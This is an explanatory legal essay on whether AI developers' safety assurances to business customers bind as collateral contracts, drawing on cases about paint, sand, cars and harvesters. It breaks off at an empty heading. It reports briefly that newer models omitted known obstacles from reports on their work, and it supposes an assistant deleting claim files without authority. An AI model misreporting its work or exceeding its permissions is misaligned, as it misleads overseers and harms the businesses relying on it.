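# When an AI developer's safety assurances to business customers bind as collateral contracts

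## What developers tell deployers, and why its legal status matters

A collateral contract is a separate contract that accompanies a main one. One side makes a promise, and in return the other side enters into the main contract. Lawyers use the idea when a buyer signed a deal partly because of a statement by the seller, or by a company behind the seller, that the signed document leaves out. Courts developed the doctrine in disputes over shares, paint and farm machinery. Businesses now choose AI models partly on what the developers say about safety and reliability, and when a buyer has relied on such a statement, the question is again whether it was a promise.

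### The parties and their documents

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains an AI model and supplies it to others. A deployer is a business that builds a product or service on the model or uses it in its own operations, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant or a software firm whose coding tool runs on another company's model. End users are the people who use what the deployer built. They rarely see anything the developer wrote, but their losses often lead the deployer to seek someone to share the cost.

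Many deployers buy access to a model through a reseller, meaning a cloud platform or other intermediary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, deployers can get that model from Anthropic or through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The chain can also include data providers, compute providers, hosting suppliers, brokers and application developers, according to lawyers at the firm CMS in the UK chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

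The main contract is the one under which the deployer gets the model, whether from the developer or a reseller. Other contracts may matter too. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways From the Contracting Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit* (2026) points out that a supplier of an AI product may itself license the model from a third party, which adds a second set of terms.

Statements about safety and reliability reach a deployer by several routes:

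- Sales emails and calls, in which a developer's account manager or engineer answers one customer's question about one use.
- Answers to security questionnaires, the long forms that a buyer's security and compliance staff send to a supplier before they approve it. The answers are specific and in writing, and the supplier knows who is asking and usually why.
- Marketing pages, which anyone can read.
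- Model documentation: the model cards, system cards, safety reports and technical guides in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits.
- Published safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a developer sets out how it will handle models that reach given levels of danger.
- The signed terms themselves, with any schedules on data, security or service levels.

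The routes connect, as when Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 briefly covers safeguards and refers readers to the system card for the detail. The documents also change, and the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) begins with a change log. A deployer that wants to rely on a sentence in such a document would do well to keep a dated copy.

Model documentation fits awkwardly in this list because developers write it for several audiences at once. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents and their companion policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi found that developers compress internal test evidence into scorecards, threshold statements and summaries tied to a named company policy, while much of the underlying evidence stays inside the company. A deployer who reads a one-line conclusion in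 a system card often has no practical way to check it.

### Three real statements

Some of what developers publish reports a measurement. The *Safety overview* (2026) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That statement concerns a past result, so it was true or false when OpenAI published it. It is also narrower than a hurried buyer might think, because the tasks were OpenAI's own and the figure compares two models without showing how often either misbehaves.

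A safety figure also applies only to one version of a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A deployer that chose GPT-6 Astra in September and moved to GPT-6.2 Astra in November cannot assume the old figure still applies.

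Other statements are general. Anthropic writes on the Fable 5.2 page that it extensively tests and evaluates its models "to ensure they meet Anthropic's standards for safety, security, and reliability". The claim of extensive testing is a statement of fact about Anthropic's practice, but the rest is harder to pin down because the standards are Anthropic's own and the sentence gives no level for them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), similarly refers to "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", and a judge would have to decide what counts as strong.

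An assurance can also concern future conduct. By default, Anthropic requires customers of its Fable models to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. It is preparing a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. According to the product page, until that system is ready, "eligible customers can continue using Claude Fable 5.2 with ZDR" (zero data retention). A hospital that cannot leave patient data on another company's servers might choose the model because of that line. The line covers what Anthropic will allow over the coming months and comes closest of the three examples to a promise, although Anthropic never uses that word and "eligible" leaves it some control over who benefits.

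### Why the label matters

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, Hogan Lovells' commentary on the expert assessment of the same name, draws litigators' attention to two of the assessment's findings: leading systems still fail at some simple tasks, and results before deployment often do not predict performance afterwards. It therefore expects disputes over what suppliers promised, and warns that statements in tender responses, pilots and presentations can become contractual terms, collateral warranties or misrepresentations. It also doubts that suppliers can answer every complaint by saying that everyone knows AI is unpredictable, since a generic caveat may count for little against a specific claim about performance.

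Suppose an insurer wants to build a claims assistant on a model that it will buy through a cloud platform. Before signing, it asks the developer whether the model will stay within the permissions it is given, and one of the developer's engineers replies by email that it will. Six months later the assistant deletes several thousand claim files without authority. The contract with the platform contains nothing about permissions and caps the platform's liability at a year's fees, so the insurer's best hope is the email. If the email was a promise by the developer, the insurer has a claim against the developer, whether or not anyone there was careless. If it only stated the engineer's honest belief about how the model behaves, the insurer may have little or no legal recourse.

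OpenAI's published claim about GPT-6 Astra is that the model is "significantly less likely" than its predecessor to take destructive actions such as causing data loss. One deletion, or even ten, would not show that claim to be false. So a deployer's case would depend on what the statement says as well as on how a court classifies it.

### The contract law behind it

Courts decide whether the parties agreed by asking what a reasonable person in the listener's position would have understood from the words and the circumstances. They give little weight to what the speaker privately meant, so the engineer's testimony that the email was just sales chat is not a defence. The insurer also cannot win by showing that its own staff treated the email as a guarantee if no reasonable buyer would have. A statement is promissory if a reasonable listener would take the speaker to be undertaking to answer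 for its truth or fulfilment, and most of the case law on collateral contracts concerns which statements meet this test.

Unless a promise is made in a formal deed, English law enforces it only for someone who gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Consideration need not be money or go to the person who made the promise. The insurer paid the developer nothing for the email, but it signed a contract with the platform, and that can be sufficient if the developer expressly or implicitly asked it to sign.

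The insurer also faces the rule of privity, under which only the parties to a contract can sue or be sued on it. The developer is not a party to the insurer's contract with the platform, so that contract gives the insurer no claim against the developer. A 1999 Act of Parliament relaxed the rule in England by letting outsiders enforce a term that the parties meant to benefit them. The Act could help the insurer if the developer's contract with the platform had a term for the benefit of the platform's customers, but it does not make the developer liable under a contract it never made. A collateral contract avoids the problem because it is a second contract, made directly between developer and deployer.

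The remedy for a false statement depends on whether the statement is a term or a representation. A term is part of what one side has promised. If it is untrue, damages aim to put the other side where it would have been had the statement been true. A representation is a statement of fact that induces someone to enter a contract but is not itself promised. If it is false, the listener may be able to undo the contract, or to recover damages that aim to put it where it would have been had it never relied on the statement. Those damages often depend on whether the speaker was dishonest or careless.

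A court can give a developer's statement one of four labels, and each leaves the deployer in a different position:

- A promise gives a claim for breach if it fails, even against a developer that was honest and careful.
- A representation may give a claim for misrepresentation if it was false and helped to induce the contract.
- An opinion gives nothing merely because it proves wrong, though it may if the developer did not hold it or lacked the facts that it implied.
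- Puffery, praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on, gives nothing.

Some statements on developers' own pages belong at the bottom of the list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) carries the headline "A new standard for professional work", and it is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove it. In its September safety overview, OpenAI says it views alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, which a reasonable reader would recognise as an opinion.

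Most sentences about safety fall somewhere between these, and the label depends on the setting as well as the words. On a public page, the result from the 54,000 Codex tasks is a report of a past experiment. If a deployer asked in a questionnaire how often the model exceeds its authority, and the developer answered with the same figure, a court might well treat it as closer to a commitment. The labels can also overlap. A promise that something is already true is usually a statement of fact as well, so a deployer may plead both.

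### Which law, and how much of it concerns AI

The legal status of a developer's assurances varies between legal systems, and four matter most here. The doctrine comes from English courts, and courts elsewhere still start from English cases. Australian judges have drawn the sharpest line between a promise and an opinion, which is useful because developers' safety documents contain so many estimates. In Canada, an Ontario court held a manufacturer to the claims in its sales brochure although the farmer had bought the machine from a dealer. A deployer that relies on a developer's web page and buys from a cloud platform is in much the same position. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, where sales law also recognizes express warranties. An express warranty is a seller's factual statement or promise that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. A statement of fact can therefore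 bind without any separate sign that the seller meant to guarantee it, but it is uncertain how far this law, written for goods, extends to a model that customers reach over the internet. A deployer in London may also need the American rules if its main contract names the law of an American state.

None of these systems has much law on AI assurances. A brief search in late 2026 found no court that had enforced a foundation-model developer's safety assurance to a deployer as a collateral contract. The search may have missed cases, and arbitrations and settlements are usually private. But related material also suggests that there is little law on the subject. The CMS lawyers in the Chambers guide sort the most important UK decisions on AI into six clusters (intellectual property, data protection, liability for AI outputs, employment, consumer protection and competition), and none of them covers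 what suppliers told business customers before the customers signed.

In the closest recent ruling, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), Delaware Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary judgment, a ruling on part of a case without a full trial, and declined to treat claims about AI capability as mere puffery. The company had presented its AI as a working product to attract investment. The decision helps deployers because it shows a respected commercial court taking such claims seriously as statements of fact. It does not help them show that an assurance was a promise, which is harder, because the claim was for fraud and the court did not have to find that anyone had promised anything. Claimants have also sued AI companies over their own descriptions of their products, as in Kahn v Anthropic.

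In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes views on how existing law applies to new technology, has suggested that current rules can deal with most harms from AI. That seems right for the rules on collateral contracts, which don't depend on what the product is. A judge considering the insurer's email would ask the same questions that earlier judges asked about paint. These tests are old and fairly stable, but how a court would apply them to a system card or a safety policy is much less certain. A deployer would also have to overcome the written terms, which commonly include an entire agreement clause, stating that the signed document contains everything the parties agreed.

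## What a collateral contract is and what has to be shown

To win on the engineer's email, the insurer would have to show that the developer in effect told it, "If you enter the main contract, we promise that X." X can concern the present (the model has no access to archived files) or the future (the model will stay within its permissions). The insurer accepts that offer by entering the main contract with the cloud platform.

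McCamus, in *Pre-contractual Representation as Warranty*, describes a collateral contract as a unilateral contract, in which one side gives a promise in exchange for an act. The promise is often implicit. The speaker states a fact, and a court finds that the speaker also guaranteed it. The deployer's act is signing the main contract, so until it signs, it owes the developer nothing and can walk away. The developer can also withdraw its offer until then, so an engineer who corrects an overconfident answer the next day, before the deployer signs, has probably withdrawn the offer in time.

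Lord Moulton gave the standard account of this structure in *Heilbut Symons and Co v Buckleton* (1912), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. He gave the example of a promise to pay someone £100 if they make a particular contract, and called that promise "in every sense of the word a complete legal contract".

### A landlord's word about the drains

The simplest cases involve only two parties. In *De Lassalle v. Guildford* (1901), a tenant had signed his copy of a lease but refused to hand it over until the landlord assured him that the drains were in good order. The landlord gave that assurance orally, but the lease did not mention the drains, and they were not in good order. According to Legum's *Brief of De Lassale v Guildford*, the Court of Appeal found that the landlord had made an oral contract alongside the lease and owed damages for breaking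 it.

The exchange is unusually easy to see there because the tenant withheld what the landlord wanted until he got his answer. Similarly, if a deployer tells the developer that it will not sign until it gets an answer about data deletion, and the developer then answers, the emails are good evidence of a bargain.

Lawyers have argued about whether such cases involve two contracts or one contract with an extra spoken term. Wedderburn (1959), in *Collateral Contracts*, quotes a textbook that called this "a nice question but not material to the result". He preferred two contracts and noted that, when the law requires a lease to be made by deed, a spoken promise cannot be a term of the lease but can still be a separate contract. The choice rarely matters for a deployer that buys directly from the developer, which will usually plead both. A deployer that buys through a reseller has to show a separate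 contract with the developer.

### The elements

The developer must have made a promise, and merely informing the deployer is not enough. The developer need not use the word "promise" or "guarantee", and Guildford apparently did not. Courts look for signs of a promise, such as whether the speaker knew much more than the listener. But there must be an actual statement. Clarke (2012), in *Product Liability Actions in Australia*, reports that the English cases had not gone beyond express promises, although she thinks they should. A developer therefore does not create a collateral contract merely by putting a model on the market for business use.

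The deployer must also have given consideration, which it does by entering the main contract. *Collateral Warranties and the Law of Mis-Statements*, a note in the *Sydney Law Review*, argues that this requirement hardly limits the doctrine, since courts can nearly always find consideration when they want to. The main exception is an assurance given after the contract is signed. A deployer that signed in March did not do so in exchange for an email it received in April, though it might rely on that email if it renewed or bought more in May.

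Only the party that gave consideration can sue. Clarke points out that this rule shuts out a buyer's family, friends and bystanders, and it would also shut out the deployer's customers. If the assistant deletes their records, they cannot sue on the assurance in the developer's email, because they did nothing in return for it. A sister company of the deployer cannot sue either, unless it signed its own contract or the deployer was buying on its behalf.

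Both sides must have intended to be bound, which courts judge from what they said and did. The *Sydney Law Review* note treats the speaker's own benefit as important evidence of this, because someone who gives free advice seldom means to enter a contract. A developer that stands to earn fees from the deployer's usage clearly does benefit. The deployer must also have reasonably believed that the person answering could commit the developer, which can be harder to show when the developer is a large company. An account executive replying to a formal questionnaire is more likely to meet this requirement than a researcher chatting at a conference.

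The promise has to be certain enough for a court to tell whether the developer kept it. A promise that drains were "in good order" was certain enough. Wedderburn suggests that the main contract has to be certain too. He argues that in a sale on credit, no collateral contract can exist until the buyer knows the finance company's terms. For that reason, a deployer's consideration will usually be signing the main contract, and an agreement in principle to use the model would not be enough.

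Finally, the deployer must have relied on the statement, at least in part. Clarke warns that this is harder to show for a buyer who tests the product and trusts its own expertise. This is a problem for careful deployers, who run a pilot before they commit. A pilot weakens the case for reliance most on matters it could have settled, such as how often the assistant misreads a claim form, and much less on matters no customer can test, such as whether the developer keeps copies of prompts. A deployer can hurt its case more by signing a statement that it relied only on its own inspection, as the buyer did in the Manitoba Court of Appeal's *Andronyk v. Williams* (1985).

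The *Sydney Law Review* note disputes that reliance belongs in this list, arguing that it affects what the claimant can recover but not whether the contract exists. This seems a tidier account of the theory, but a deployer would have to prove reliance either way.

### Lord Moulton's warning

The House of Lords stated the doctrine in Heilbut Symons v Buckleton, which Buckleton, the claimant, lost. Heilbut Symons were rubber merchants selling shares in a new company. Buckleton asked the firm's representative whether it was bringing out a rubber company, and the representative said it was. Buckleton asked if the company was all right, and the representative replied, "We are bringing it out". Buckleton said that was good enough and took 5,000 shares at a premium. The shares then fell in value.

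The jury found no fraud, but it found that the company was not properly a rubber company and that the firm had warranted that it was. The House of Lords set the verdict aside because there was no evidence of a warranty fit to put before a jury. Buckleton had relied on the firm's general reputation.

Lord Moulton warned that collateral contracts "must from their very nature be rare". People who want to add a promise to a deal would normally add it to the main contract, so a court should be suspicious of a claim that they made a second one. He required strict proof of the terms and of all parties' intention to contract. He also wanted to protect the rule, as it stood in 1912, that an innocent misstatement gave no right to damages. That rule would have meant little if any statement that induced a contract could become a warranty.

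Both reasons are weaker for a deployer today. Since 1967 an English statute has allowed damages for many careless misstatements, so there is less reason to keep collateral contracts rare. The point about amending the main contract applies only when the person who made the promise is a party to that contract. A deployer that buys through a cloud platform cannot bind the developer by writing the developer's promise into the platform's terms, so a second contract, with the developer, is the natural way to do so.

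Later courts have found collateral contracts fairly often. Clarke writes that Lord Moulton's prediction that they would be rare has proved "untrue in practice", and quotes Wedderburn's 1959 view that the three-party kind must be a common phenomenon. Many examples come from hire purchase, in which a finance company buys a car from the dealer and hires it to the customer. In *Andrews v Hopkinson* the dealer called a second-hand car "a good little bus". Its defective steering caused a collision, and the dealer had to pay even though the customer's contract was with the finance company.

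Leasing Life's *Representations that equipment was fit for purpose created enforceable collateral contract* describes a more recent case. Ash hired a forklift from a finance company after the supplier, Manton, told Ash the machine was fit for purpose. Ash stopped paying, had no defence when the finance company sued, and settled for everything due plus interest and costs. Ash then recovered from Manton. A deployer that still owes its reseller a year's committed fees for a model it can't use might bring a similar claim against the developer.

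Courts still require proof of intention. In *Carman Construction v Canadian Pacific* (1982), a contractor preparing a tender asked the railway how much rock it would have to remove. An employee gave a figure, but the contractor's manager could not remember the employee's name. The Supreme Court of Canada found too little evidence that the employee meant to guarantee the figure, and added that a guarantee would have contradicted the main contract. A deployer whose only evidence is a half-remembered sales call would face much the same difficulty.

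### When someone else makes the sale

The leading three-party case is the King's Bench Division's *Shanklin Pier, Ltd. v. Detel Products, Ltd* (1951). Shanklin Pier Ltd had hired contractors to repair its pier on the Isle of Wight and paint it with bituminous paint. According to LawTeacher's *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (2021), a director of Detel approached the owners with a new product, and the owners could change the terms of their contract with the contractors. Detel assured the owners that its paint was suitable and would last at least seven years. The owners told the contractors to use it, and the contractors bought it. The paint began to peel after three months, and the owners had to pay to have the pier repainted.

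Detel denied giving any warranty and argued that in any case it was not a party to the contract under which the owners had the work done. Mr Justice McNair was satisfied that Detel's statements would have been warranties if the owners had bought the paint from Detel themselves. The only remaining question was consideration. He saw no reason why it could not consist of causing a third party to buy the paint, or of "some other act for the benefit of" the maker, and he held Detel liable.

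A deployer can check for a collateral contract by asking whether the developer's statement would have been a promise if there had been no reseller and, if so, what the deployer did in return.

The second leading case is *Wells (Merstham) v Buckland Sand and Silica*, which the *Sydney Law Review* note analyses at length. The claimant grew chrysanthemums in a mixture of peat and sand that could contain only a little iron oxide. Its manager, Mr Russell, visited the defendant's sand pit and explained what he needed. A Mr Clark recommended a sand called B.W., showed him an analysis with a low iron content and told him he could rely on deliveries matching it. He also suggested the nursery would do better to arrange its own transport.

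The nursery bought the first load from the pit. To save on transport, it then ordered from Hall & Co., a builders' merchant, whose driver collected the sand from the same pit. There was no evidence that the sand company knew these loads were for a nursery. The sand had four times the iron oxide content given in the analysis, and the nursery suffered unprecedented losses of plants. It claimed £2,500, of which the parties attributed £550 to the first load.

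Mr Justice Edmund Davies awarded all of it. Because Clark had been honest, the nursery could have recovered nothing on the later loads if his statements had been mere inducements. But the judge found that Clark had given a warranty, and thought it pure chance that the nursery had bought most of the sand through someone else. He said a collateral contract about goods requires a promise or assertion that the buyer may reasonably regard as made with an intention to contract, and a purchase in reliance on it.

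The note's reviewer said this formula "begs the question", because all the difficulty lies in the phrase about intention. That criticism seems fair. The two ingredients are useful mainly because they do not depend on who the seller was, whether the person who gave the warranty was paid, or whether that person knew of the particular order.

A deployer that buys through a cloud platform is in the nursery's position, because the developer has answered its question about the model and the platform supplies the model. The developer does not need to know which platform the deployer chose or when it placed its order. If the deployer asks a software contractor to build the product and tells it to use a particular model, the facts are closer to *Shanklin Pier*, because the contractor buys the access and the deployer only specifies the model.

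*Shanklin Pier* also helps when the main contract came before the assurance. Many businesses have a general agreement with a cloud platform for years before they consider using an AI model, so they cannot claim that they signed it because of the developer's assurance. The pier owners had also hired their contractors before Detel gave its assurance, and they changed the contractors' instructions in response to it. A deployer that enables a new model under an existing agreement, and starts paying for it, has done something similar.

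In *Wells* the same sand came from the same pit whoever paid for it, but the *Sydney Law Review* note suggests that a court might confine a warranty to direct sales if someone had to work on the goods before reselling them. A developer could similarly argue that its assurance does not cover sales through a reseller that adds its own filters or runs the model with different settings.

Edmund Davies J also held that a warranty given before anyone discusses a particular purchase lasts only for a reasonable time. The reviewer doubts that this is a rule of law, because the parties could agree on a longer period, but accepts it as a presumption. Sand from one pit presumably changes slowly, whereas developers can replace a model within a couple of months, so a reasonable time for an assurance about one model may be short.

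### Statements made to everyone

The developer may never have spoken to the deployer. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the defendant advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks as directed. The claimant followed the directions and was still using the ball when she caught influenza. The Court of Appeal rejected all of the company's arguments, which included most of those a developer might make about a public web page.

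In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co, the company argued that its advertisement was a mere puff. Lord Justice Lindley replied that the company had announced a deposit of £1,000 at a bank to show its sincerity, and he could see no purpose for that except to rule out the idea that the offer meant nothing. The company also objected that nobody can contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen answered that it had made an offer to the world but a contract only with those who performed the conditions. They did not have to notify the company first.

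The company also called the promise too vague because it had no time limit. Lindley LJ preferred to read it as protection for a reasonable time after use, and Bowen LJ as protection while the person was still using the ball, but the claimant won on either reading. So a promise can be unclear in some cases and still be certain enough for the case in hand. If a developer promises that its model will respect a customer's permissions, the parties could dispute borderline cases, but the developer is in breach on any sensible reading if the model deletes thousands of files without authority.

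*Carlill* involved an explicit promise to pay a fixed sum, which few advertisers make. *Lambert v Lewis* shows how English courts treat more ordinary promotion. A towing hitch on a farmer's Land Rover failed, and the trailer came loose and caused a serious accident. The farmer sought compensation from the garage that had supplied the hitch. The garage would normally have claimed against its own supplier but, as Clarke recounts, could not remember which distributor it had bought from. So it claimed directly against the manufacturer on a collateral contract. The trial judge, Mr Justice Stocker, accepted that the garage had relied on the manufacturer's good name in the trade, but held that neither that reputation nor the manufacturer's advertising amounted to a warranty.

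Canadian courts have been more generous. The farmer in *Murray v Sperry Rand* (1979) bought a harvester from a dealer after reading the manufacturer's brochure, which gave the machine's capacity as 45 to 60 tons an hour. It harvested only 16. The brochure was the only link between farmer and manufacturer, yet Mr Justice Reid of the Ontario court held the manufacturer liable for its claims. He saw no significant difference between this manufacturer and the paint maker in *Shanklin Pier*. He found that the brochure was strongly promotional and went well beyond supplying specifications, and wrote, "It was, in my opinion, a sales tool." The dealer and the distributor were also liable, because they had visited the farm and repeated the claims.

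A couple in New Brunswick bought a swimming pool from a dealer after seeing the manufacturer's magazine advertisement and brochure, which described the pool as guaranteed for fifteen years. It became unusable after four years because the dealer had installed it badly. According to vLex's *Storey v Price*, the court found a collateral contract with the manufacturer. The full guarantee excluded faulty installation, but Clarke explains that the exclusion did not bind the buyers because the advertisement and brochure had not given them reasonable notice of it. AI developers do something similar when they put a claim on a product page and its qualifications in a system card. Whether a link from the page to the card gives reasonable notice would probably depend on how prominent the link is and how surprising the qualification is.

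Australia's High Court reached the opposite result in *International Harvester v Carrigan's Hazeldene* (1958), on facts similar to those in *Murray*. A farmer saw a hay baler at an agricultural show, received a pamphlet, talked to one of the manufacturer's staff and bought the machine from a dealer who later went bankrupt. The court found too little evidence of a contract with the manufacturer. Clarke hopes courts have become more willing to help since then, but doubts that an English or Australian court would enforce a single vague advertisement.

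American courts have mostly avoided looking for a second contract. In *Randy Knitwear, Inc. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1962), a New York Court of Appeals case, a clothing manufacturer had bought fabric from two mills that treated it with Cyanamid's resin. Cyanamid advertised in trade journals and by direct mail, and supplied labels stating that the fabric "Will Not Shrink or Stretch Out of Fit". The clothes shrank, and the manufacturer claimed more than $208,000.

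Cyanamid asked the court to dismiss the claim because it had no contract with the buyer. Judge Fuld refused and dropped the requirement of privity for a maker's express warranties, since modern buyers rely on what manufacturers publish and often buy from someone else. He also rejected Cyanamid's defense that it had made only the resin, because it had chosen to make a statement about the finished fabric and could pursue the mills if they were at fault. A court might treat an AI developer the same way if it publishes claims about products built on its model as well as about the model itself.

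The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead; it did not decide that the labels were false. Three of the seven judges agreed only because Cyanamid had repeated its claims on labels that travelled with the goods, and would otherwise have left the privity rule alone. The New York Court of Appeals also decided the case before the state's Commercial Code took effect in 1964, so a deployer today would have to deal with the Code as well.

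### What the successful claimants had in common

Most of the successful claimants relied on a statement that could be checked: seven years, the iron content in an analysis, 45 to 60 tons an hour, fabric that would not shrink. The hire-purchase customers won on vaguer assurances, "a good little bus" and "fit for purpose", but those dealers were talking to one customer about one machine. It seems that the more remote the speaker was, the more definite the words had to be. The most definite were in *Carlill*, where the claimant had no contact with the company at all.

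In *Naken v General Motors*, the Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that advertisements calling a car "tough reliable and durable" could amount to promises to the buyers who relied on them. The appeal was about who could join a class action, and no court had yet had to decide whether those words were a promise. The judges required the class to leave out buyers who had never seen or relied on the advertisements.

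Buckleton and the garage in *Lambert* lost for a related reason. Both had trusted the business behind the product, but neither could point to a definite statement they had relied on. Some deployers likewise choose an AI developer for its reputation for taking safety seriously. That may be sensible, but it gives them no promise they can enforce.

The case law on these points is uneven. *Shanklin Pier*, *Wells* and *Murray* were single-judge decisions, and *Murray* and *International Harvester* are hard to reconcile on their facts, which suggests that some of these cases could have gone either way. Direct contact with the customer certainly helps. In *Haley v Ford*, a customer had spoken to the company's local manager and seen an advertisement suggesting that a truck would run about 150,000 miles without major repairs. The trucks kept breaking down, and Ford was liable even though the customer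 had bought them through a finance arrangement.

### Three deployers

The insurer with the engineer's email has the best case of the three. It asked about a specific matter, as Russell did at the sand pit, and got a definite answer. It then signed with the platform, which is consideration under *Shanklin Pier* and *Wells*. A promise that the model will stay within its permissions is clear enough for a court to tell whether it was broken. The insurer would still have to show that it signed partly because of the email, ideally with an internal approval that refers to it. The developer's best argument is probably that there was no intention to contract, because no reasonable insurer expects one engineer to guarantee the behaviour of a system that everyone knows to be fallible. It would also point to any hedging in the email. If the reply was a flat "yes, it will", and the engineer knew that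 the insurer was waiting for it before signing, the insurer should have a good chance of succeeding.

Suppose a travel company reads OpenAI's result from the 54,000 Codex tasks and, without ever speaking to OpenAI, buys access to GPT-6 Astra through a cloud platform. The figure's precision helps the company's case, but even if OpenAI had guaranteed the figure, the company could show a breach only by proving that OpenAI had misreported the test. A month of poor results from its own assistant would not prove that.

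Suppose instead that a developer's product page states that the model will never send an email without the user's approval. An Ontario court following *Murray* might well enforce that statement, because the page is a sales tool and the claim is definite. In England the customer would have to overcome *Lambert*, and its lack of direct contact with the developer would count against it. The same sentence in a long technical document that is frank about the model's failures would look less like a sales tool. In New York the narrower group of judges in *Randy Knitwear* might have asked whether the page was more like a trade-journal advertisement or a label. Documentation that the platform shows to customers when they select the model seems closer to a label, which goes with the goods to each buyer, than a post on the developer's blog does.

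The last deployer is a small software firm that downloads a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and runs the model on its own machines. The developer charges nothing. The download page states that the developer removed all medical records from the training data, but this turns out to be false.

The firm bought nothing, but it could rely on *Carlill* to argue that it gave consideration. Lindley LJ held that using the smoke ball as directed was enough, both because it was inconvenient and because wider use would lead to sales. A developer that gives away weights may also hope that wide use will bring customers to its paid services. Clarke thinks *Carlill* was probably not a collateral contract at all, because the claimant used the ball and did not enter another contract, but the label would matter little to the firm. If the firm had to accept a licence that placed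 obligations on it, it could also argue that the licence was a main contract with the developer.

Intention is harder to show. The smoke ball company asked people to use its product in a particular way and promised them money if it failed. A developer that posts free weights usually just makes them available, often under a licence that disclaims all warranties, and a reasonable firm would hesitate to read a guarantee into that. The firm would have a stronger case if it had written to the developer about the training data, explained that it was building software for hospitals and received a clear answer before it started work. That exchange would be close to Russell's conversation at the sand pit, although the sand company, unlike the developer, was being paid for its product.

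## How courts decide whether a statement was a promise

The disputes over paint, sand and harvesters were mostly about whether the speaker had promised anything. In *Oscar Chess v Williams* (1957), the English judge Lord Denning said that the answer depends on the parties' words and behaviour rather than their thoughts. It is enough if "an intelligent bystander would reasonably infer that a warranty was intended".

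The court puts the bystander in the parties' position. Chief Justice Gibbs of Australia took this approach in *Hospital Products*, in a passage that the Federal Court of Australia later applied in *Gooch v Byrt Ford* (1989). In *Hospital Products*, a man named Blackman had lied in negotiations and never meant to be bound. Gibbs said that Blackman's "secret thoughts" could not protect him if his listeners had reasonably taken him to be promising. For an AI assurance, the bystander therefore knows roughly what a business buyer knows about AI, including that models make mistakes, and has read the emails in which the deployer explained what it wanted the model for.

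The Australian test may be slightly stricter. In the High Court of Australia's *Crown Melbourne Limited v Cosmopolitan Hotel (Vic) Pty Ltd* (2016), three of the judges asked what a reasonable person in the parties' position "would necessarily have understood to have been intended". "Necessarily" is stronger than "reasonably infer", though it is not clear that the difference would change many results.

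### The signs courts weigh

Courts look at several signs together, and none of them is decisive alone:

- Who had the knowledge. A statement is more likely to be a promise if the speaker knew the facts, or could easily find them out, and the listener could not. Atiyah (1971), in *Misrepresentation, Warranty and Estoppel*, writes that courts readily find an intention to warrant when a seller speaks about matters peculiarly within the seller's own knowledge.
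- How important the point was. *Book Review*, a critical notice of a textbook on misrepresentation in the law review of Victoria University of Wellington, concludes from the cases that the more important the topic, the more likely a court is to treat the statement as a term.
- Whether the speaker told the listener to check. In *Ecay v Godfrey* the seller of a boat called it sound but advised the buyer to have it surveyed, and the court found no warranty. In *Schawel v Reade* a buyer was examining a horse when the owner told him he need not look for anything because the horse was perfectly sound. The buyer stopped looking, and the House of Lords held that the owner had given a warranty.
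- How firm and specific the words were. Commercial Motor's *The Validity of Warranty* (1962) reports a Court of Appeal decision that "as far as I know the vehicle is mechanically sound", a stock phrase in sales of used lorries, is not necessarily a warranty.
- How close the statement came to the signing. A seller who makes a claim in the first meeting and never repeats it is in a better position than one who repeats it as the buyer picks up the pen.
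- Whether the parties left the statement out of a later written contract. If they wrote down everything else that mattered, the omission suggests that they did not regard the statement as binding.

Words such as "I promise" or "I assure you" help show that a statement was a promise, but they are not conclusive. The Wellington reviewer gives the example of one house seller who says "it is sound" and another who says "I promise you it is sound". Either statement may be a term, depending on the circumstances.

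### The private seller and the dealer

Two English cases about used cars are the standard illustration of the first sign. In each, the seller made an honest but false statement, and the courts treated only one of the statements as a promise.

In *Oscar Chess*, Mr Williams traded in a Morris to a firm of car dealers and told them it was a 1948 model. It was a 1939 model and worth much less. Unlike the dealers, he had no special knowledge of cars, and he was only repeating the date in the registration book, which someone had apparently altered before his family owned the car. The Court of Appeal held, by a majority, that he had not promised that the car was a 1948 model.

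In *Dick Bentley Productions Ltd v Harold Smith (Motors) Ltd* (1965), the seller was a car dealer. *Representation or Contractual Term*, a case note in the *Sydney Law Review*, gives the facts. Dick Bentley had dealt with Harold Smith for some years and told him he was looking for a "well vetted" Bentley car. Smith had already said he could find out the history of cars. Smith found one and told Bentley it had done only 20,000 miles since being fitted with a replacement engine and gearbox. Later that day Bentley brought his wife to see the car and repeated the mileage to her in front of Smith. He bought it for £1,850. The car had actually done nearly 100,000 miles, which Smith could have discovered by asking the manufacturers, who kept a history of every car they made. Bentley claimed £400 for breach of warranty, and the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the judgment in his favour.

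Most of the other signs also favoured Bentley. Smith gave a number, knew that Bentley cared about the car's history, and heard the figure repeated on the day of the viewing without correcting it. But the main difference from *Oscar Chess* is that Smith was the one who could check the figure. On that point, a developer answering questions about its own training data or test results is in Smith's position. A salesperson at a cloud platform who repeats the developer's product page is closer to Williams, at least if the customer can read the same page.

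### Lord Denning's presumption

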